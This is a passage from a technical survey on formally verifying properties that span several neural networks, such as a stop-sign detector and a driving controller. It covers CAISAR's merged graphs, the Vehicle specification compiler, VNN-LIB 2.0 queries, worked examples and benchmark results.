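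A property can also include models other than neural networks, such as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares an input with stored training examples. CAISAR translates it into the same kind of graph, so it could serve as a detector in a product query. Alberti and colleagues tested the translation on ten robustness tasks with a support vector machine that classifies handwritten digits. On the translated graph, PyRAT gave the same answers as SAVer, a verifier built only for support vector machines. PyRAT was 350 to 550 times slower, taking about 20 seconds per task compared with 35 to 53 milliseconds for SAVer.

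Roy and colleagues object to merged files as such, for reasons that the section on VNN-LIB 2.0 explains.

### Requirements in feet, networks in scaled numbers

One of the ACAS Xu requirements, φ1, concerns an aircraft that is far away and much slower than one's own. If the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, one's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the other aircraft's speed is at most 60 feet per second, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

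The network never reads these numbers. Its training data had gone through a *normalisation*, which subtracts a mean from each measurement and divides by a range. For the distance, CAISAR uses

z = (distance − 19,791)/60,261,

so 55,947.691 feet becomes about 0.6. The limit of 1,500 on the score becomes 3.991. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference between the quantities in a requirement and the numbers a network reads the *embedding gap*. Resizing an image before a network reads it creates the same gap.

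Engineers have usually closed it by converting the limits by hand, as the CAISAR manual's page *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* does for φ1. There the distance may be at most 0.67985777 in scaled units, which is 60,759.91 feet under the formula above, although the network's range ends at 60,760. The hand-converted numbers fit a mean of 19,791.091 instead of 19,791. A difference of an inch is harmless, but a solver can't detect a larger error either, since it receives only the converted numbers.

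CAISAR lets the user write the normalisation into the property instead. The property then uses feet and seconds, and the scaling becomes a few nodes in front of the network. In the queries in Bobot's test file, the lower limit on the distance is 55,947.69 feet, but the output limit is the normalised value 3.991 because CAISAR has already converted it.

For a single network, converting the input set works just as well as adding layers. *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, an example from the verification tool JuliaReach, shifts and scales the input set before it reaches the controller. With two networks, this fails when they scale their inputs differently. Suppose the detector in the small example reads 2·x1 − 1 while the controller reads x1. The converted ranges, −1 to 1 and 0 to 1, don't link the two inputs, so the solver could again report a false counterexample. The query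 therefore has to include the scaling, with x1 as the shared input.

### Scaling, cropping and averaging as layers

Cameras make the same problem larger. A controller may read the full colour picture while the stop-sign detector reads a small grey one. The usual steps from one to the other are all simple sums:

- scaling subtracts a constant from each value and divides by another;
- cropping keeps some pixels and drops the rest, like a Gather node;
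- conversion to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values by a weighted sum of the three;
- averaging replaces each block of, say, 2×2 pixels by a quarter of their sum.

Each preprocessing step has the form z = Ax + b, with a fixed matrix A and vector b, and so does any chain of such steps. The product query therefore contains f(Af·x + bf) and g(Ag·x + bg), where x is the raw camera image and each network has its own matrix and vector. The extra layers contain no ReLUs, so they add no new cases for the solver to consider.

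They can even disappear. If the detector's first layer computes Wz + c, then on the raw picture it computes (WA)x + (Wb + c), so the engineer can store WA and Wb + c as the new weights and leave out the preprocessing nodes. Cutting values off at 0 and 1, another common step, is not a plain sum, but two ReLUs per value encode it exactly:

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

The shared input has to be the raw picture because most of these steps lose information. An average of 0.5 may come from two grey pixels or from a black one and a white one, so the controller's input could not be computed from the averaged picture. Starting from the raw picture also makes counterexamples easy to check, since an engineer can run the car's real preprocessing code on the picture that the solver returns.

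A few common steps don't fit this pattern. A crop that follows the sign around the picture depends on the picture's content, whereas a crop at a fixed position always selects the same entries. A detector may also take the controller's hidden values as input instead of a version of the picture, as in the highway steering study described later.

### A detector that reads rounded numbers

Rounding is a step that bound-propagation tools can't usually encode exactly, because it jumps. The variable ε in the CAISAR example suggests a way round this. It is an extra input with its own range, added to x1 before nn2 reads the result. The same device can stand for an error of limited size. (Bobot's tests contain such a variable too, between −1 and 1, as a sixth input beside the five measurements of ACAS Xu.)

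Take the controller and detector from the hand-worked example:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and g = ReLU(x1 − 0.5).

Now let the detector read r, which is x1 rounded to the nearest 0.1. Rounding moves a number by at most 0.05, so the query says

r = x1 + e, with e between −0.05 and 0.05,

and the detector computes g = ReLU(r − 0.5). As a merged graph, the Input node holds (x1, x2, e). The controller reads x1 and x2 through a Concat node, and the detector reads the output of an Add node for x1 + e.

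The requirement was "if g ≥ 0.2, then f ≥ 0.2". If g ≥ 0.2, then r ≥ 0.7. Since r is at most x1 + 0.05, x1 is at least 0.65, and f is at least 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. The guaranteed brake score has fallen from 0.2 to 0.15, and the property no longer holds. The solver will return a counterexample such as x1 = 0.65, x2 = 0 and e = 0.05.

This counterexample is real if the program rounds ties up. At (0.65, 0) the detector then receives 0.7 and outputs 0.2, while the controller outputs 0.15. Some programs round ties to the even digit instead, so 0.65 becomes 0.6 and (0.65, 0) is not a violation. But (0.66, 0) still is, because 0.66 becomes 0.7 however ties are rounded, and the controller outputs only 0.16.

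The relation between x1 and r is looser than rounding, because it allows r to be any number within 0.05 of x1, whereas the real r is always a multiple of 0.1. The difference matters if the detector's threshold is raised to 0.22, which changes the property to "if g ≥ 0.22, then f ≥ 0.2". With real rounding, this property holds. g ≥ 0.22 requires r ≥ 0.72, and the next multiple of 0.1 is 0.8, so x1 is at least 0.75 and f is at least 0.25. But the query still has a solution at x1 = 0.67, x2 = 0 and e = 0.05, where r is 0.72 and f is 0.17. Running the real program on this input shows that this is not a real counterexample, because the program rounds 0.67 to 0.7 and the detector outputs 0.2, which is below the threshold.

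As with relaxing "<" to "≤", an error bound that really covers the step can cost proofs, but it can't produce a false one.

Whether a step counts as exactly encodable depends on the solver. A MILP solver can handle this one with a whole number k from 0 to 10 and the constraints

r = k/10 and −0.05 ≤ r − x1 ≤ 0.05.

It would prove the property with a threshold of 0.22 and refute it with a threshold of 0.2. At a tie, both neighbouring values of k satisfy the constraints, so this encoding covers every rounding rule. The encoding needs one whole-number variable for each rounded input, which means one per pixel for a picture.

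Images do need error variables, because image software often rounds brightness to one of 256 levels after resizing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rounding error is at most 0.5/255, or about 0.002. For a detector that reads 16×16 grey pixels, one error variable per pixel adds 256 inputs to the query. These inputs make the query harder for any tool that splits input ranges, even though each range is tiny.

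### Two sensors and a guessed relation

Sometimes neither network's input can be computed from the other's. For example, a controller and a detector may use different distance sensors. Both sensors measure the same road, but each has its own noise, so neither reading determines the other. The query then needs two sets of input variables, and someone has to choose the relation between them.

In the small example, suppose the controller reads u and the detector reads v in place of x1, with |u − v| ≤ d. The same steps as for rounding give a guaranteed brake score of 0.2 − d. If the real sensors never differ by more than 0.03, the true minimum is 0.17.

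If an engineer cautiously sets d = 0.1, the solver can guarantee only a brake score of at least 0.1. For a requirement of at least 0.15, it reports a violation at u = 0.6 and v = 0.7, a pair of readings that never occurs. If the engineer trusts the sensors too much and sets d = 0.01, the guaranteed score rises to 0.19. The solver then proves a requirement of at least 0.18, although the real sensors can deliver u = 0.67 and v = 0.7, where the controller outputs 0.17.

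The second mistake is much more dangerous, because a false proof comes with no input that anyone could examine.

Even the first mistake takes more work to detect than with preprocessing. Running both networks on u = 0.6 and v = 0.7 confirms the scores, but checking whether that pair can occur requires knowledge of the sensors. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) make a similar complaint about robustness checks on images. They argue that existing work often overlooks whether an expert would accept a counterexample as genuine.

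People also use weak relations for convenience. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", stored as 0 or 1. Stating this exactly requires an "or", which makes the query harder to solve, so people usually require only that the number lie between 0 and 1. The solver may then return a meaningless value such as 0.97.

The largest difference within any recorded pair of readings is a lower bound for d, but fog or a loose bracket could produce a larger difference. If both sensors measure the same quantity, the car can compare their readings while driving and treat the proof as void whenever they differ by more than d.

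The form of the relation matters as much as its size. Suppose one camera's picture is brighter than another's by the same small amount at every pixel. If a single variable e represents the shift, so that v = u + e for every pixel, the solver can only brighten or darken the whole picture. If each pixel has its own variable, the solver can add any faint pattern, and robustness research has long shown that such patterns fool classifiers. Both relations allow the same maximum difference per pixel, but the second will produce many more false counterexamples.

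Where a good model of the sensors exists, it is better to have the networks share the scene rather than the sensor output, as Yang and colleagues did for the drone with lidar.

### ACAS Xu with raw measurements

Alberti and colleagues measured how putting the normalisation into the file affects verification. They ran two versions of each of the ten properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark, using one network per property. One version took inputs that were already scaled, while the other took raw measurements and had CAISAR add the scaling to the graph. The two versions have the same answer in exact arithmetic. Each query had a time limit of about four minutes.

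The tools were the ReLU network verifier nnenum, PyRAT, and Marabou, which was run both directly and through its Python interface, maraboupy. The table uses the results from the paper's January 2026 revision, with nnenum's eight proofs and two counterexamples on scaled inputs taken as correct.

| Tool | Correct answers, scaled inputs | Correct answers, raw inputs | Failures on raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
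| nnenum | 10 | 7 | 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | 8 timeouts, 4 of them new |
| maraboupy | 7 | 0 | 6 timeouts, 4 of them new, and 4 wrong counterexamples |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | all 10, because it does not support Concat |

Only 9 of the 30 correct answers remained, although the change adds just a subtraction and a division per input. The two Marabou rows and the nnenum row give little evidence about whether the problem itself became harder, because Marabou could not read the new file and nnenum, when it didn't crash, took at most 9 seconds, about as long as before.

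PyRAT's losses look more like a real slowdown. It proved φ10 in 13 seconds with scaled inputs but ran out of time with raw ones. It still proved φ1 and φ2 with raw inputs, but φ2 took 38 seconds instead of 19. The added layers may not be the only cause. The instructions in *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software package for an earlier version of the paper, specify one PyRAT configuration for the scaled queries and another for the raw ones.

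The wrong counterexamples are the most worrying result. On φ4, φ5 and φ9, maraboupy proved the property in 36 to 222 seconds with scaled inputs, but reported a violation within about 5 seconds with raw inputs. On φ10 it reported a violation with both kinds of input, while the other three tools proved the property with scaled inputs, so the added layers can't be the cause there.

Alberti and colleagues suggest that number formats may be the cause, since CAISAR writes its properties in double precision while the networks compute in single precision, but they leave the question open. Rounding a distance of 60,000 feet to single precision changes the scaled input by less than a millionth, which could only matter for a property that holds with almost no margin. An error in how the interface reads the edited graph seems at least as likely. Running the original network on each returned input would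 show whether it is a violation. A user with only one tool might not have thought to check this, and CAISAR makes it easy to compare tools because they all use the same property file.

The claim that CAISAR uses existing verifiers "without modifying them" also needs qualification, because the earlier software package includes two small patches. One removes Marabou's requirement that all inputs have the same shape. The other removes nnenum's requirement that a network's input appear only once in the graph. A product query breaks the second requirement because the shared input has to reach every network. The patches change only how the tools read files, but according to the package's description, they "somewhat" contradict the claim.

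### Two properties over several networks

The ACAS Xu test has only one network per query. Alberti and colleagues also tried two properties with two networks each.

In the first, nn1 passes its output to nn2. For every example in a dataset, the user allows each input of nn1 to change by up to 0.01 and requires that nn2 still give the example's correct label the highest score. With a time limit of one hour, Maraboupy returned "invalid", while nnenum and PyRAT timed out. Marabou could not check the merged file, again because it does not support some of the file's operations.

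Alberti and colleagues say that maraboupy most likely found a counterexample. Maraboupy made errors on ACAS Xu, so this answer isn't reliable until someone has run the two networks on the input. Even a real counterexample might be trivial, because the property also covers the unchanged examples, and a single one that the pair of networks gets wrong refutes it.

The second property applies the two networks in parallel to the same input, as with the detector and controller. It requires their first outputs to differ by at most 0.125 for every input of five entries between 0 and 1. Every tool timed out on this property.

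These tests show that CAISAR can turn such properties into files that verifiers accept, but none produced a proof of a property over two networks. They also don't show whether merging is the obstacle to such a proof, because Alberti and colleagues did not run the same properties through a tool that keeps the networks separate, such as Xie and colleagues' extension of Marabou.

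## Compiling quantified properties over several networks: Vehicle

CAISAR moves a property's arithmetic into the network file. Vehicle, a specification language with its own compiler, instead rewrites the formula into a form that a solver accepts and leaves the network files unchanged. Its users can write "for all", "there is", if-then-else conditions and any number of network applications. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the full algorithm, which in its current form produces VNN-LIB 2.0.

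### The stop-sign rule, step by step

Let Y(x) and N(x) be the detector's scores for "yes" and "no", and L(x), R(x), A(x) and D(x) the controller's scores for its four commands. Each of these is one entry of g(x) or f(x), so each contains a network application. The rule is:

for all x between 0 and 1: if Y(x) ≥ N(x), then D(x) > L(x) and D(x) > R(x) and D(x) > A(x).

The compiler turns it into a query as follows:

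1. Because the rule starts with "for all", the compiler negates it and records the negation. It pushes the "not" inward until only comparisons remain, then reverses those. The task is now to find an x between 0 and 1 with Y(x) ≥ N(x) and at least one of L(x) ≥ D(x), R(x) ≥ D(x) and A(x) ≥ D(x).
2. It gives every network application fresh input and output variables, and notes that the fresh input equals whatever the user passed to the network. The formula contains g(x) twice and f(x) six times, which makes eight inputs and the equations X1 = x, X2 = x and so on up to X8 = x.
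3. It solves one of these equations for x and substitutes the result, x = X1, everywhere else. The user's variable is gone, and the other seven inputs now equal X1.
4. It merges applications of the same network to equal inputs. One copy of g remains, with input X1, and one copy of f, with input X3, together with the equation X3 = X1.
5. It writes out the two networks and the remaining constraints as a query.

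The equation X3 = X1 links the inputs. An engineer encoding the query by hand can forget this equation, but here it follows automatically from writing the same x in both places.

Step 4 matters most for the solver. If each network has thirty ReLUs, eight copies contain 240 and two copies only 60. The 2022 version merged applications only if their inputs were written identically. The current version merges them after step 3, so it also uses equations from the property. In Daggitt and colleagues' example, a property applies one network to four differently written 2×2 inputs. The equations imply that three of them are equal, so two applications are enough.

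Vehicle also handles "or" differently now. The 2022 version moved every "or" to the outside and made a separate query for each alternative, so the stop sign property became three queries. The current version can keep all three alternatives in one query, because VNN-LIB allows "or" and each alternative gives the same solution, x = X1. It still splits the property when the alternatives give different solutions, for example v = X in one and v = X + 2 in the other.

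Conditionals need one more step. With the small controller and detector from the hand-worked example, an engineer might write the requirement as

f(x) ≥ (if g(x) ≥ 0.2 then 0.2 else 0).

The compiler first moves the "if" outward, so that it chooses between two statements instead of two numbers:

if g(x) ≥ 0.2 then f(x) ≥ 0.2 else f(x) ≥ 0.

A violation is then either g(x) ≥ 0.2 with f(x) < 0.2, or g(x) < 0.2 with f(x) < 0. The second case is impossible because f ends in a ReLU, but the compiler doesn't take this into account and leaves the case for the solver to rule out.

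A property may also pass one network's output to another. For an image generator G that feeds a classifier f, the user writes f(G(z)). Step 2 then equates f's input variables with G's output variables, without changing either network file.

### Solving for the user's variables

A VNN-LIB query can mention only the networks' inputs and outputs, which is why x had to disappear. That was easy because both networks read x itself. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, a 2025 overview with the same title as the first paper, give an example that takes some algebra. A controller keeps a car on a straight road in a crosswind. It reads the current and the previous measurement of the car's distance from the middle of the road, p and q, and returns a change of velocity c. The requirement is:

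if p and q lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, then −1.25 < c + 2p − q < 1.25.

The network reads scaled numbers, X0 = (p + 4)/8 and X1 = (q + 4)/8. Solving for the user's variables gives p = 8·X0 − 4 and q = 8·X1 − 4. The range becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625 for both inputs, and the requirement fails in two ways:

- c + 16·X0 − 8·X1 ≤ 2.75;
- c + 16·X0 − 8·X1 ≥ 5.25.

Vehicle turns each into a query. CAISAR would have kept p and q as inputs and added a scaling layer. Vehicle adds no layers, but its constraints can mix inputs with outputs, as they do here, and many solvers based on bound propagation don't accept such constraints. If the solver finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

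The 2022 version of the example had no scaling and used a network with more than 20,000 neurons, which Daggitt and colleagues admit is far bigger than the task requires. Marabou proved both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The researchers then used the result in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that the car never leaves the road. The proof assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

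Elimination can fail if the networks together read too little of the shared input. For example, suppose a picture has four pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The controller reads only the first pixel, P, and the detector reads the average of all four, M. This gives two equations for four unknown pixels. The published algorithm can solve for two of the pixels and then stops with an error.

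The overview also mentions Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for removing variables from inequalities, and here it would help. The other three pixels can add up to anything from 0 to 3, so the exact relation between the two networks' inputs is

0 ≤ 4M − P ≤ 3.

If the controller reads all four pixels, the problem doesn't arise, because they determine M.

Solving for thousands of pixels one at a time would be slow because the usual method for n equations takes about n³ steps. The compiler therefore treats a whole image as a single variable and splits it into rows or single pixels only when it must. In tests by Daggitt and colleagues, compile time for robustness and monotonicity grew in proportion to the number of inputs, from 100 to 6,000. When they turned this optimization off, compiling the robustness property soon became impractical. The ten ACAS Xu properties took half a second to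 compile and produced 42 queries.

These tests time only the compiler. None of the Vehicle papers reports a solver's result on a query over two different networks, so they don't show whether solvers can handle such queries.

### From the solver's answers to a verdict

A specification may contain several quantified statements, each with its own variables. Vehicle arranges their queries in a tree. Each branching point is an "and" or an "or", and each leaf holds a list of queries and records whether the compiler negated the statement.

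| Statement | What the solver searches for | When the statement holds |
|---|---|---|
| For all inputs x, P(x) | an x that violates P | every query is UNSAT |
| There is an input x with P(x) | an x that satisfies P | at least one query is SAT |
| For every index i from 1 to n, P(i) | as for n statements joined by "and" | all n hold |
| There is an index i with P(i) | as for n statements joined by "or" | at least one holds |
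| S and T | the queries of both | both hold |
| S or T | the queries of both | at least one holds |

Quantifying over an index is only shorthand, since the compiler can write out all n cases. For example, the stop-sign rule could replace its three comparisons with "D(x) is higher than the score of every other command".

The tree makes it easy to combine the stop-sign rule with the check, mentioned earlier, that the detector outputs "yes" on at least one input:

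(for all x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate") and (there is an x with g(x) = "yes").

The first half requires the solver to return UNSAT, and the second requires SAT. The second half can also be proved without a solver, by finding a single photograph on which g outputs "yes".

A check of this kind catches mistakes in the range of inputs as well. The intermediate steps printed in the 2022 paper limit the car's sensor readings to 3.25 ≤ p ≤ −3.25. No number satisfies this, so a solver would return UNSAT for every controller. (The final queries have the bounds the right way round.)

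The position of a quantifier relative to "or" changes the meaning. The stop-sign rule is "on every picture, g outputs 'no' or f decelerates". "Either g outputs 'no' on every picture, or f decelerates on every picture" is a much stronger requirement that no useful car meets. Vehicle compiles the stop-sign rule into one leaf and the stronger requirement into two.

### Numbering the networks for Marabou

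In 2022, Marabou's query language used the fixed names x0, x1 and so on for the network's inputs, and y0, y1 and so on for its outputs. These names left no way to refer to a second network, or to the same network on a second input.

Daggitt and colleagues proposed putting all network applications in a fixed order and continuing the count from one to the next. Suppose the stop-sign networks read a picture of only two pixels, and the controller comes first. Its inputs are x0 and x1, and its scores for left, right, accelerate and decelerate are y0 to y3. The detector's inputs are then x2 and x3, and its scores for "yes" and "no" are y4 and y5. One of the three queries looks like this:

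- x0 to x3 lie between 0 and 1;
- x0 = x2 and x1 = x3;
- y4 ≥ y5;
- y0 ≥ y3.

Old queries keep their meaning, because with a single network the numbering is the same as before.

Marabou's solving engine needed no new method to handle several networks. It does not represent a network as a unit. It stores neurons as variables and the connections between them as constraints, so a second network only adds more of each. Only the language used to write queries assumed a single network, as Xie and colleagues' extension of Marabou confirmed the same year. The Vehicle team had not yet implemented its proposal, so at that point Marabou could check only Vehicle properties that applied one network once.

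Marabou 2.0 no longer has this limit. Wu and colleagues report that Vehicle uses it as the default verifier because it has a richer query syntax than more specialised tools. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives each network its own named inputs and outputs, so the running count is unnecessary.

### What the compiler still rejects

The first version of Vehicle rejected a property as simple as "there is a v with f(v + 2) ≤ 0" because it could not rearrange the equation X0 = v + 2 into v = X0 − 2. The current version can do this, but the transformations it allows on the user's variables depend on the algebra program it uses. If that program handles only linear equations, only linear transformations are allowed.

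The current algorithm accepts non-linear constraints, but few solvers do. According to the 2025 overview, Vehicle reports an error for such constraints because Marabou supports only linear ones.

The first version also banned quantifiers inside the condition of an "if". The current version allows them, but under the published rules, compilation stops if the whole "if" sits inside another quantifier. One branch requires the condition to be true and the other requires it to be false. Negating "there is" gives "for all", so one of the branches mixes "there is" with "for all".

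Some Vehicle specifications run to more than 300 lines, so an error message has to point to the cause. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023) use the type checker for this in *Compiling higher-order specifications to SMT solvers*. The type checker checks the specification a second time under stricter rules, which track whether an expression is linear and which quantifiers it contains. If the specification breaks these rules, the checker's derivation shows where the problem arose.

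A bug in the compiler could make Vehicle report a false property as proved. The 2025 overview reports an Agda-checked proof that the compilation to solver queries is sound. The paper on the current algorithm argues for soundness informally and leaves a full formal proof to future work, so the Agda proof probably doesn't cover that algorithm.

### "For every x there is a y"

Vehicle rejects any property that nests "there is" inside "for all", or the reverse. Such properties do come up with a detector and a controller. In the small example, suppose x2 is a sensitivity setting that the car's software can choose between 0 and 1, while x1 comes from the camera. When the detector reports a sign, the car should be able to brake firmly but not violently:

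for every x1 with g ≥ 0.2, there is an x2 with 0.8 ≤ f ≤ 0.9.

This is true. The detector's condition means x1 ≥ 0.7, and x2 = 1.3 − x1 always gives f = 0.8. No single value of x2 works for every x1, because f rises by 0.3 as x1 goes from 0.7 to 1, and the permitted band is 0.1 wide.

The negation is that there is an x1 with g ≥ 0.2 such that, for every x2, f is below 0.8 or above 0.9. Negating swaps the quantifiers, which leaves a "for all" over x2. A standard query cannot express this, because the solver is free to choose every variable. If an engineer lets it choose x2 as well, it may return x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0, where f = 0.2. But x2 = 0.6 works for the same x1, so this result is not a counterexample to the original property. An UNSAT result would be sound, but it would prove that every x2 works, which is far more than required.

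Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey consider this restriction unavoidable with current solvers. There are ways round it for particular properties.

One is to supply a formula for y. Writing x2 = 1.3 − x1 into the property leaves only "for every x1", which Vehicle can compile. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does the same for control systems by fixing a rule that computes the control from the state, instead of requiring that a suitable control exists. A proof with the formula also proves the original property, but a failed proof may only mean that the formula was a poor choice. For ordinary programs, *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (2025) describes Hypra, a tool that lets users add such choices as hints.

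Sometimes the best y is easy to identify. If the requirement were only f ≥ 0.8, the software should always choose x2 = 1. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to check a learned function that marks out a safe region, in which every state must have some permitted control that keeps the system inside. In the systems studied, the control enters the condition linearly, so the best choice for each control variable is always its upper or lower limit. This turns "there is a control" into a maximum, and bound propagation can check the resulting condition. The method verified larger networks than SMT-based methods could.

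The remaining option is a finite list of candidates. Suppose the engineer starts with x2 = 0.5, which works for x1 between 0.8 and 0.9. The solver returns x1 = 0.7 as a failure, so the engineer adds 0.6. It then returns x1 = 1, and the engineer adds 0.4. The three settings cover every x1 from 0.7 to 1, so the query "find an x1 for which all three fail" is UNSAT, which proves the property. Every candidate adds another copy of the controller to the query, so a long list soon requires a lot of computation, and a y with many coordinates usually needs a long list.

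In theory the general problem is solvable for ReLU networks, because Bollig's decidable logic allows any order of quantifiers. One of his exercises has this form: for every output y there is an input x that produces it. But such properties are probably harder to check than ordinary ones. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies backdoor triggers, small patches that make a network assign an attacker's chosen class to every picture containing them. A network is free of them if for every patch there is a picture on which the patch fails. Wurm proves that when each pixel of the patch has a finite set of possible values, deciding whether a trigger exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often their quantifiers alternate. Ordinary verification of ReLU networks is on the first level.

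Therefore, no method can settle all such cases with a polynomial number of ordinary queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few complexity theorists expect. Trying every patch works only for tiny patches, because a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels has 512 versions and a 5×5 patch has about 34 million. It is an open question whether the problem is equally hard when pixels, like the sensitivity setting, can take any real value.

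At least one general SMT solver accepts a single quantifier alternation. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025) notes that Yices has had a dedicated algorithm for "there is ... for all" queries since version 2.2. A small ReLU network could be encoded for Yices as an ordinary formula. Larger networks would probably be too hard, since Yices failed on most of Katz and colleagues' simple ACAS Xu queries, which contained no alternation.

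## Keeping the networks separate in the query: VNN-LIB 2.0

Vehicle leaves the network files unchanged, so its queries have to refer to several networks at once. The first version of VNN-LIB did not allow this because it numbered inputs and outputs without naming a network, much as Marabou's old query language did. In version 2.0, every network has its own declaration. Daggitt announced the new standard in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), and Roy and colleagues set out its theory in May 2026.

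Version 1.0 also had no written grammar, and solvers had come to accept incompatible variants of the language. Version 2.0 has a grammar, type rules and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues also wrote all three in Agda, so a computer has checked that they fit together.

### The controller and detector as a query

The hand-worked example has a controller f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and a detector g = ReLU(x1 − 0.5). After a first line that gives the version, its query looks like this:

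```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output F real [1]))

(declare-network detector
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output G real [1]))

(assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[1] 0.0) (<= U[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== U[0] V[0]))
(assert (== U[1] V[1]))
(assert (and (>= G[0] 0.2) (< F[0] 0.2)))
```

Each operator comes before its arguments, so (< F[0] 0.2) means F[0] < 0.2, and the indices start at 0. The first two assertions keep the controller's inputs between 0 and 1. The next two tie the detector's inputs to them, so V needs no limits of its own. The last assertion describes the violation, in which the detector reaches its threshold and the controller doesn't.

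A variable must be written with one index per dimension, so no single assertion can equate two whole pictures. Equating two 224×224-pixel colour pictures takes 150,528 equalities. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that version 1.0 needed a couple of thousand lines for a robustness property that fits on one line in mathematics. Version 2.0 doesn't make such files shorter, though a compiler like Vehicle can write them.

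Neither declaration includes a file name. When starting the solver, the user specifies which ONNX file belongs to which declaration, and the solver matches inputs and outputs by their order. Roy and colleagues chose this design so that users don't have to rewrite a query after re-exporting a network with different internal names.

Both networks in the example take two numbers and return one, so type checking can't detect when a user swaps the two files. If they are swapped, the solver searches for an input with f ≥ 0.2 and g < 0.2, and it finds (0, 1), where f is 0.5 and g is 0. This input is a counterexample to the converse of the intended property.

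### What the solver searches for

A query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true. In the example, the solver chooses only the inputs U and V, and the two network files determine F and G. For U = V = (0.7, 0), both scores are exactly 0.2, so the last assertion fails. The earlier proofs showed that some assertion fails for every other choice too, so the answer is UNSAT.

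The published grammar has "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. It has no "not", no "if ... then" and no quantifiers, so an engineer or a compiler has to rewrite these before writing the query, as Vehicle does when it negates a property and reverses the comparisons.

Negating the whole property removes the "for all" and usually the implication as well, but an implication can remain if it is an assumption about the inputs. Suppose the car's software guarantees that x2 is at most 0.5 whenever x1 is at least 0.9. The query can include this as

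```
(assert (or (< U[0] 0.9) (<= U[1] 0.5)))
```

With floating-point types, reversing a comparison doesn't always negate it. An undefined calculation such as infinity minus infinity returns NaN ("not a number"), and under the usual rules both NaN ≥ 0.2 and NaN < 0.2 are false. A controller that outputs NaN therefore fails the requirement f ≥ 0.2, but the query above would miss this failure because it checks for f < 0.2. Adding (!= F[0] F[0]) as an alternative covers this case, since only NaN is unequal to itself.

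### Copies, variants and hidden values

Three further keywords describe how networks relate to each other or give access to their insides.

**equal-to** declares that two networks are the same file, which is a stricter requirement than computing the same function. A monotonicity query, for example, declares f once, then declares a second network as equal to f, with its own inputs and outputs. A third copy must refer to the first declaration, not the second, which rules out circular references.

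**isomorphic-to** declares that two networks have the same graph but may have different weights. This is common when an engineer retrains a network and wants to know whether the new version still behaves like the old one. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to define similar behavior. Given the same input, either the outputs may differ by at most ε, or both networks must choose the same class.

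Both keywords let a solver reuse work. If two copies of a network have the same input ranges, the bounds on one are also valid for the other. If the weights differ, the bounds generally do too, and the solver can use one set only as a starting point for the other. Roy and colleagues expect drastic gains in efficiency but report no measurements.

**declare-hidden** names a value inside a network so that assertions can refer to it. A query can then equate a controller's hidden values with a detector's inputs. This makes the query depend on the ONNX file, because the declaration must include the graph's own name for the value. If a new export changes that name, someone has to update the query.

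### The case for and against merging

Roy and colleagues object to merging because a solver can't share bounds between copies of a network and because the verified file is not one of the files that run in the car.

The first objection matters for monotonicity and global robustness, which compare several runs of the same network. It does not apply to the stop-sign rule, because the controller and detector are different networks that share only their input.

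The second applies to every product query, but how much it matters depends on how far the merged file departs from the deployed ones. CAISAR adds a few nodes and sometimes replaces one operation with an equivalent one. The NN4Sys benchmark went much further. According to its description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it includes a database index built from a tree of small networks, where the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Existing tools couldn't handle that switch, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace the whole tree. A proof about that network doesn't cover any of the original ones.

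Version 2.0 could express the switch with separate networks and an "or". With two networks in the second stage and a first-stage prediction P, the violation would be

(P < 0.5 and the first network's output is wrong) or (P ≥ 0.5 and the second network's output is wrong).

When the files are kept separate, the solver has to join the networks itself, and it can still do so incorrectly. Agate, for example, builds a single model out of the networks and the property before it starts. But a joining error in one solver affects only that solver and may be revealed by comparing its answers with another's, whereas an error in a merging tool affects every solver that reads the merged file.

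The main argument for merging is that it works with solvers that accept only one network. Version 2.0 doesn't require solvers to support more than one. Its standard command line lets a solver report that it handles only single networks. Roy and colleagues included this so that developers could adopt the new language before supporting its advanced features.

A merged file also makes the shared input explicit, so bound propagation can cancel terms that come from it. A solver that receives U, V and the equalities between them must replace V with U before it can cancel those terms.

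Some calculations still have to go into a network file because VNN-LIB 2.0 can't express them. It has no sine or cosine functions, so the power-grid benchmark mentioned at the start would still need its physical constraints inside the network.

Keeping the networks in separate files can cause version conflicts. Each ONNX file records which version of the operation set it uses, and the solver should currently stop with an error if the files in a query use different versions. The versions could easily differ if a regulator publishes the detector and a manufacturer builds the controller. Someone would then have to convert one of the files, and the verified file would again differ from the deployed one. Roy and colleagues mention discussions about relaxing the requirement that versions match.

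### Networks that read different number types

Each declaration gives its inputs and outputs a type, such as float32 for ordinary single-precision numbers or int32 for whole numbers. The two sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the language never converts one type into another. A query therefore can't compare a float16 value with a float32 value, even though every 16-bit floating-point number is also a 32-bit one.

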